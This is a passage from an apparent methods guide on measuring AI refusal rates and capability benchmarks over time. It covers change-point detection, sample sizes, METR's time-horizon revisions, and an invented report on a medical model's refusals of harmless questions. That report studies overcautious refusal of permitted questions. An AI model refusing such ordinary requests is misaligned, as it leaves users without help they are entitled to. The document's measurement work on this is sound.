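|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate (%) | 10 | 12 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 13 |
| Running total | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

The alarm comes on day 6. The total was last at zero on day 3, so the best estimate is that the shift began on day 4. With these settings, a real rise to 13% takes three or four days to detect on average, and a false alarm occurs roughly once every two years. A lower threshold would detect the rise sooner but cause more false alarms.

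An evaluator with a finished series can instead try every date and choose the one that best separates a lower average from a higher one. The best of 200 candidate dates will look impressive even in random data, so the evidence for it has to be stronger than for a date chosen in advance.

The date of a break helps identify its cause only if the evaluator has logged changes to the test. If refusals rose on the day a new judge model took over, the judge is the most likely cause. If the judge and the model changed on the same day, the date can't show which one was responsible, so it is better to change one at a time. As controls, the evaluator can also score the same stored replies every day and run an open model whose weights never change through the same software. If either score moves, the fault is in the test.

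### How many prompts a comparison needs

To compare refusal rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level with 80% power, the evaluator needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent prompts per version. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For a rise from 10% to 13%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.1131) / 0.0009, or about 1,770.

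Asking 177 prompts ten times each also produces 1,770 replies, but it is a much weaker test, because a model that refuses a question once will probably refuse it again. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this. It is 0 if repeated replies are no more alike than replies to different prompts, and 1 if they are always the same. Asking each prompt m times multiplies the number of replies needed by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.5 and m is 10, the factor is 5.5, so the evaluator needs about 9,700 replies to 970 prompts. With only 177 prompts per version, the power falls from 80% to about 22%. An evaluator who treated all the replies as independent would also find a change about 40% of the time when there was none.

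These figures assume that each version gets its own random set of prompts. Using the same prompts for both versions usually makes a change much easier to detect, because differences between easy and difficult prompts cancel out. Suppose that, out of all the prompts, the new version refuses 4% that the old one answered and answers 1% that the old one refused. The net rise is still 3 points, but about 430 prompts, asked once per version, are enough to detect it.

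Running many tests further increases the number of prompts needed. An evaluator who tests ten topics separately at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if nothing has changed and the tests are independent. Testing each topic at the 0.5% level reduces that chance to about 5%, but each topic then needs about 3,000 prompts per version instead of 1,770.

Finding no significant change does not show that the two versions are the same, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference. To show that they are similar, the evaluator has to choose a margin in advance and show that the difference lies inside it. If both versions really refuse 10% of prompts, it takes about 3,850 independent prompts per version to have an 80% chance of showing that their rates are within 2 percentage points of each other.

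### METR's revised time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, revised its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, twice in early 2026. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1. It enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15, and it changed another 53. METR also moved the tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops. It remeasured only 14 of the 33 models with published values. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and some had been far behind the best models when they came out. METR published old and new values side by side, including these:

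| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

When METR revised its series using new tasks, the values fell for early models and rose for later ones, although the models had not changed. Progress therefore looked faster, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and accepts that the revised series measures a slightly different quantity.

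METR ran the same models in both systems to test the effect of the software separately. With the old tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. With the new tasks, it was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. METR concluded that the new software accounts for a relatively small part of the revisions. Without this comparison, nobody could have separated the effect of the new software from that of the new tasks.

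Most new values were inside the old confidence intervals, but this is weaker evidence of continuity than it seems. METR explains that the intervals show how much a result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, while the old and new sets shared most of their tasks. The old and new values should therefore be closer together than the intervals alone would suggest.

The percentages can also be misleading. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30 minutes. In that range, a small change in a model's measured ability changes its time horizon a lot. GPT-4's fall from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes may therefore reflect a smaller change in measured ability than GPT-5's rise from 138 to 214 minutes.

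The second revision corrected an error in the analysis. METR estimates a horizon by fitting a curve for the probability of success,

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure included a penalty on β that made every curve too shallow. METR (2026) reports that removing the penalty on 3 March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Since METR had kept the results of every attempt, it could recalculate the horizons without testing the models again.

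METR then tried other reasonable ways of analysing the same results. For Claude Opus 4.6, leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the horizon from almost 12 hours to just over 7. METR also replaced all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, and the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Better performance lowered the horizon because the few failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, so it crossed the 50% line later. Most of these alternatives stayed within the confidence intervals, which often extend from half the estimate to double it. Even so, a choice in the analysis can cause a break in a series.

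METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps the two series separate, labels the newer one as current, and lists the March correction in a dated log. For one long-run trend, though, METR combined them, using old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and new values for later models. It marked the three old values on the chart and called the trend "stitched", but did not convert them. If the early models would also have scored lower on the new tasks, the stitched trend understates growth.

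Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published another update to the suite in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR had already found that AI systems do worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it. Adding open-ended tasks may therefore lower a model's score even if the model hasn't changed, and it also changes what the score measures.

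### Continue, join or restart

An evaluator can continue a series if the same instrument (prompts, definitions, judge and settings) produced every point and human checks show that the judge is about as accurate on the new version's replies as on the old one's. The most common mistake is to continue a series because the test has kept its name. If the instrument has changed but the old replies are still available, the evaluator can often rescore them all and continue the series with corrected values, as METR did in March.

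If the evaluator can apply the new instrument to only some of the old versions, the results from those versions may allow a conversion between the two series. Basing the conversion on a single version is risky, as METR's figures show. GPT-5's time horizon was 1.55 times as long on METR's new suite as on its old one. Multiplying the November 2023 GPT-4's old value by 1.55 gives 13 minutes, but METR measured 3.6 minutes on the new suite.

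A better conversion uses all seven models in the table. If we fit a straight line to the logarithms of the old and new values, each doubling of the old value corresponds to a 2.4-fold increase in the new one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an old value of 122 minutes and no new value in METR's announcement. Using the line, we estimate a new value of about 148 minutes, with a 95% range from roughly 70 to 310. The evaluator should publish this range with the estimate and label the estimate as a converted value. If the range is too wide to support the claim, joining the series doesn't help. Converting a version unlike any in the overlap, such as one far weaker than GPT-4, is even riskier because the line may not hold for that version.

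The evaluator should restart the series when no old version can be measured with both the old and new instruments, when the conversion between them differs too much from one version to the next, or when the construct itself has changed. The old series stays published with its own definitions, and no line on the chart connects it to the new one. Restarting when stored replies could be rescored is a mistake, because readers needlessly lose a comparison. A company may also be tempted to restart just as its results are getting worse. Publishing results for at least one version under both instruments makes such a restart easier to notice.

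### Retired versions and what to keep

Overlap requires access to the old version, which providers eventually withdraw. METR ran an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on its new tasks before the models became unavailable. It used its old software because the new software wasn't ready. Without those runs, neither model would have a value on the new suite.

An evaluator should look up the retirement date of every version in a series and schedule the overlap run, along with any anchor items, well before that date. A developer's promise to preserve a retired model's weights doesn't help unless outsiders can still send the model prompts. Before relying on such a promise, the evaluator should ask who will have access, for how long, and whether the system prompt and safety filters will be preserved too. Evaluators can keep their own copies of an open model's weights and the software that runs them.

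The archive determines which comparisons remain possible after a version is gone:

- Complete replies, including repeated ones and failures, so that someone can apply a new definition to them.
- The exact prompts and system prompt, with the date and every setting. TAIRC suggests publishing a cryptographic hash of instructions that have to stay secret, so that people can later confirm which ones the evaluator used.
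- The model's exact identifier, and whether it named a fixed release or one that the provider could replace.
- Tools and document collections that the model could use, with their versions.
- Category definitions, instructions to human labellers, and examples of borderline decisions.
- The judge model's version, its prompt and its individual labels.
- The scoring and analysis code, which would be needed to reproduce or correct a result like METR's.

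### A sample report

This report is invented. It concerns a model that answers medical questions, and a developer that has narrowed its definition of "refusal".

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does version 3.2 refuse harmless medical questions less often than version 3.1? |
| Versions | 3.1 (fixed release, May) and 3.2 (fixed release, September); default system prompt; temperature 1; thinking off |
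| Prompts | The same 1,800 questions for every version, each asked once in a fresh session |
| Old definition | The reply withholds anything the user asked for |
| New definition | The reply gives no help at all |
| Judge | One fixed model, which labelled every stored reply under each definition separately |
| Human check | Two people agreed labels for 200 replies from each version under the new definition; the judge matched 191 for version 3.1 and 188 for version 3.2 |
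| Software check | Version 3.1 answered 400 of the questions again in September, with 41 refusals under the old definition compared with 39 in May |
| Archive | All replies from version 3.0 onwards, prompts, settings, definitions, judge labels and code; only the total for version 2.0 |
| Next review | When the judge or a definition changes, or two months before version 3.1 retires |

| Version | Refusals, old definition | Refusals, new definition |
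|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (retired) | 14.0% | not available |
| 3.0 | 11.2% | 8.1% |
| 3.1 | 10.0% | 7.0% |
| 3.2 | 9.4% | 5.0% |

Version 3.2 gave no help at all on 5.0% of questions, compared with 7.0% for version 3.1, a fall of 2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1). Under the old definition, refusals fell by 0.6 points, with an interval from a fall of 1.8 to a rise of 0.6. Complete refusals have become less common, but there is no clear change in how often the model withholds something. The developer's earlier announcement gave 10.0% for version 3.1 under the old definition, so that figure is not comparable with the 5.0% for version 3.2.

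The evaluator decided to continue the series under the new definition from version 3.0, using relabelled replies, and to leave version 2.0 in the old series. The share of refusals under the old definition that also count under the new one was 72% for version 3.0, 70% for 3.1 and 53% for 3.2, so a converted figure for version 2.0 could be from about 7% to 10%. The evaluator will also publish results under both definitions for the next release, because users may care about partly withheld answers.
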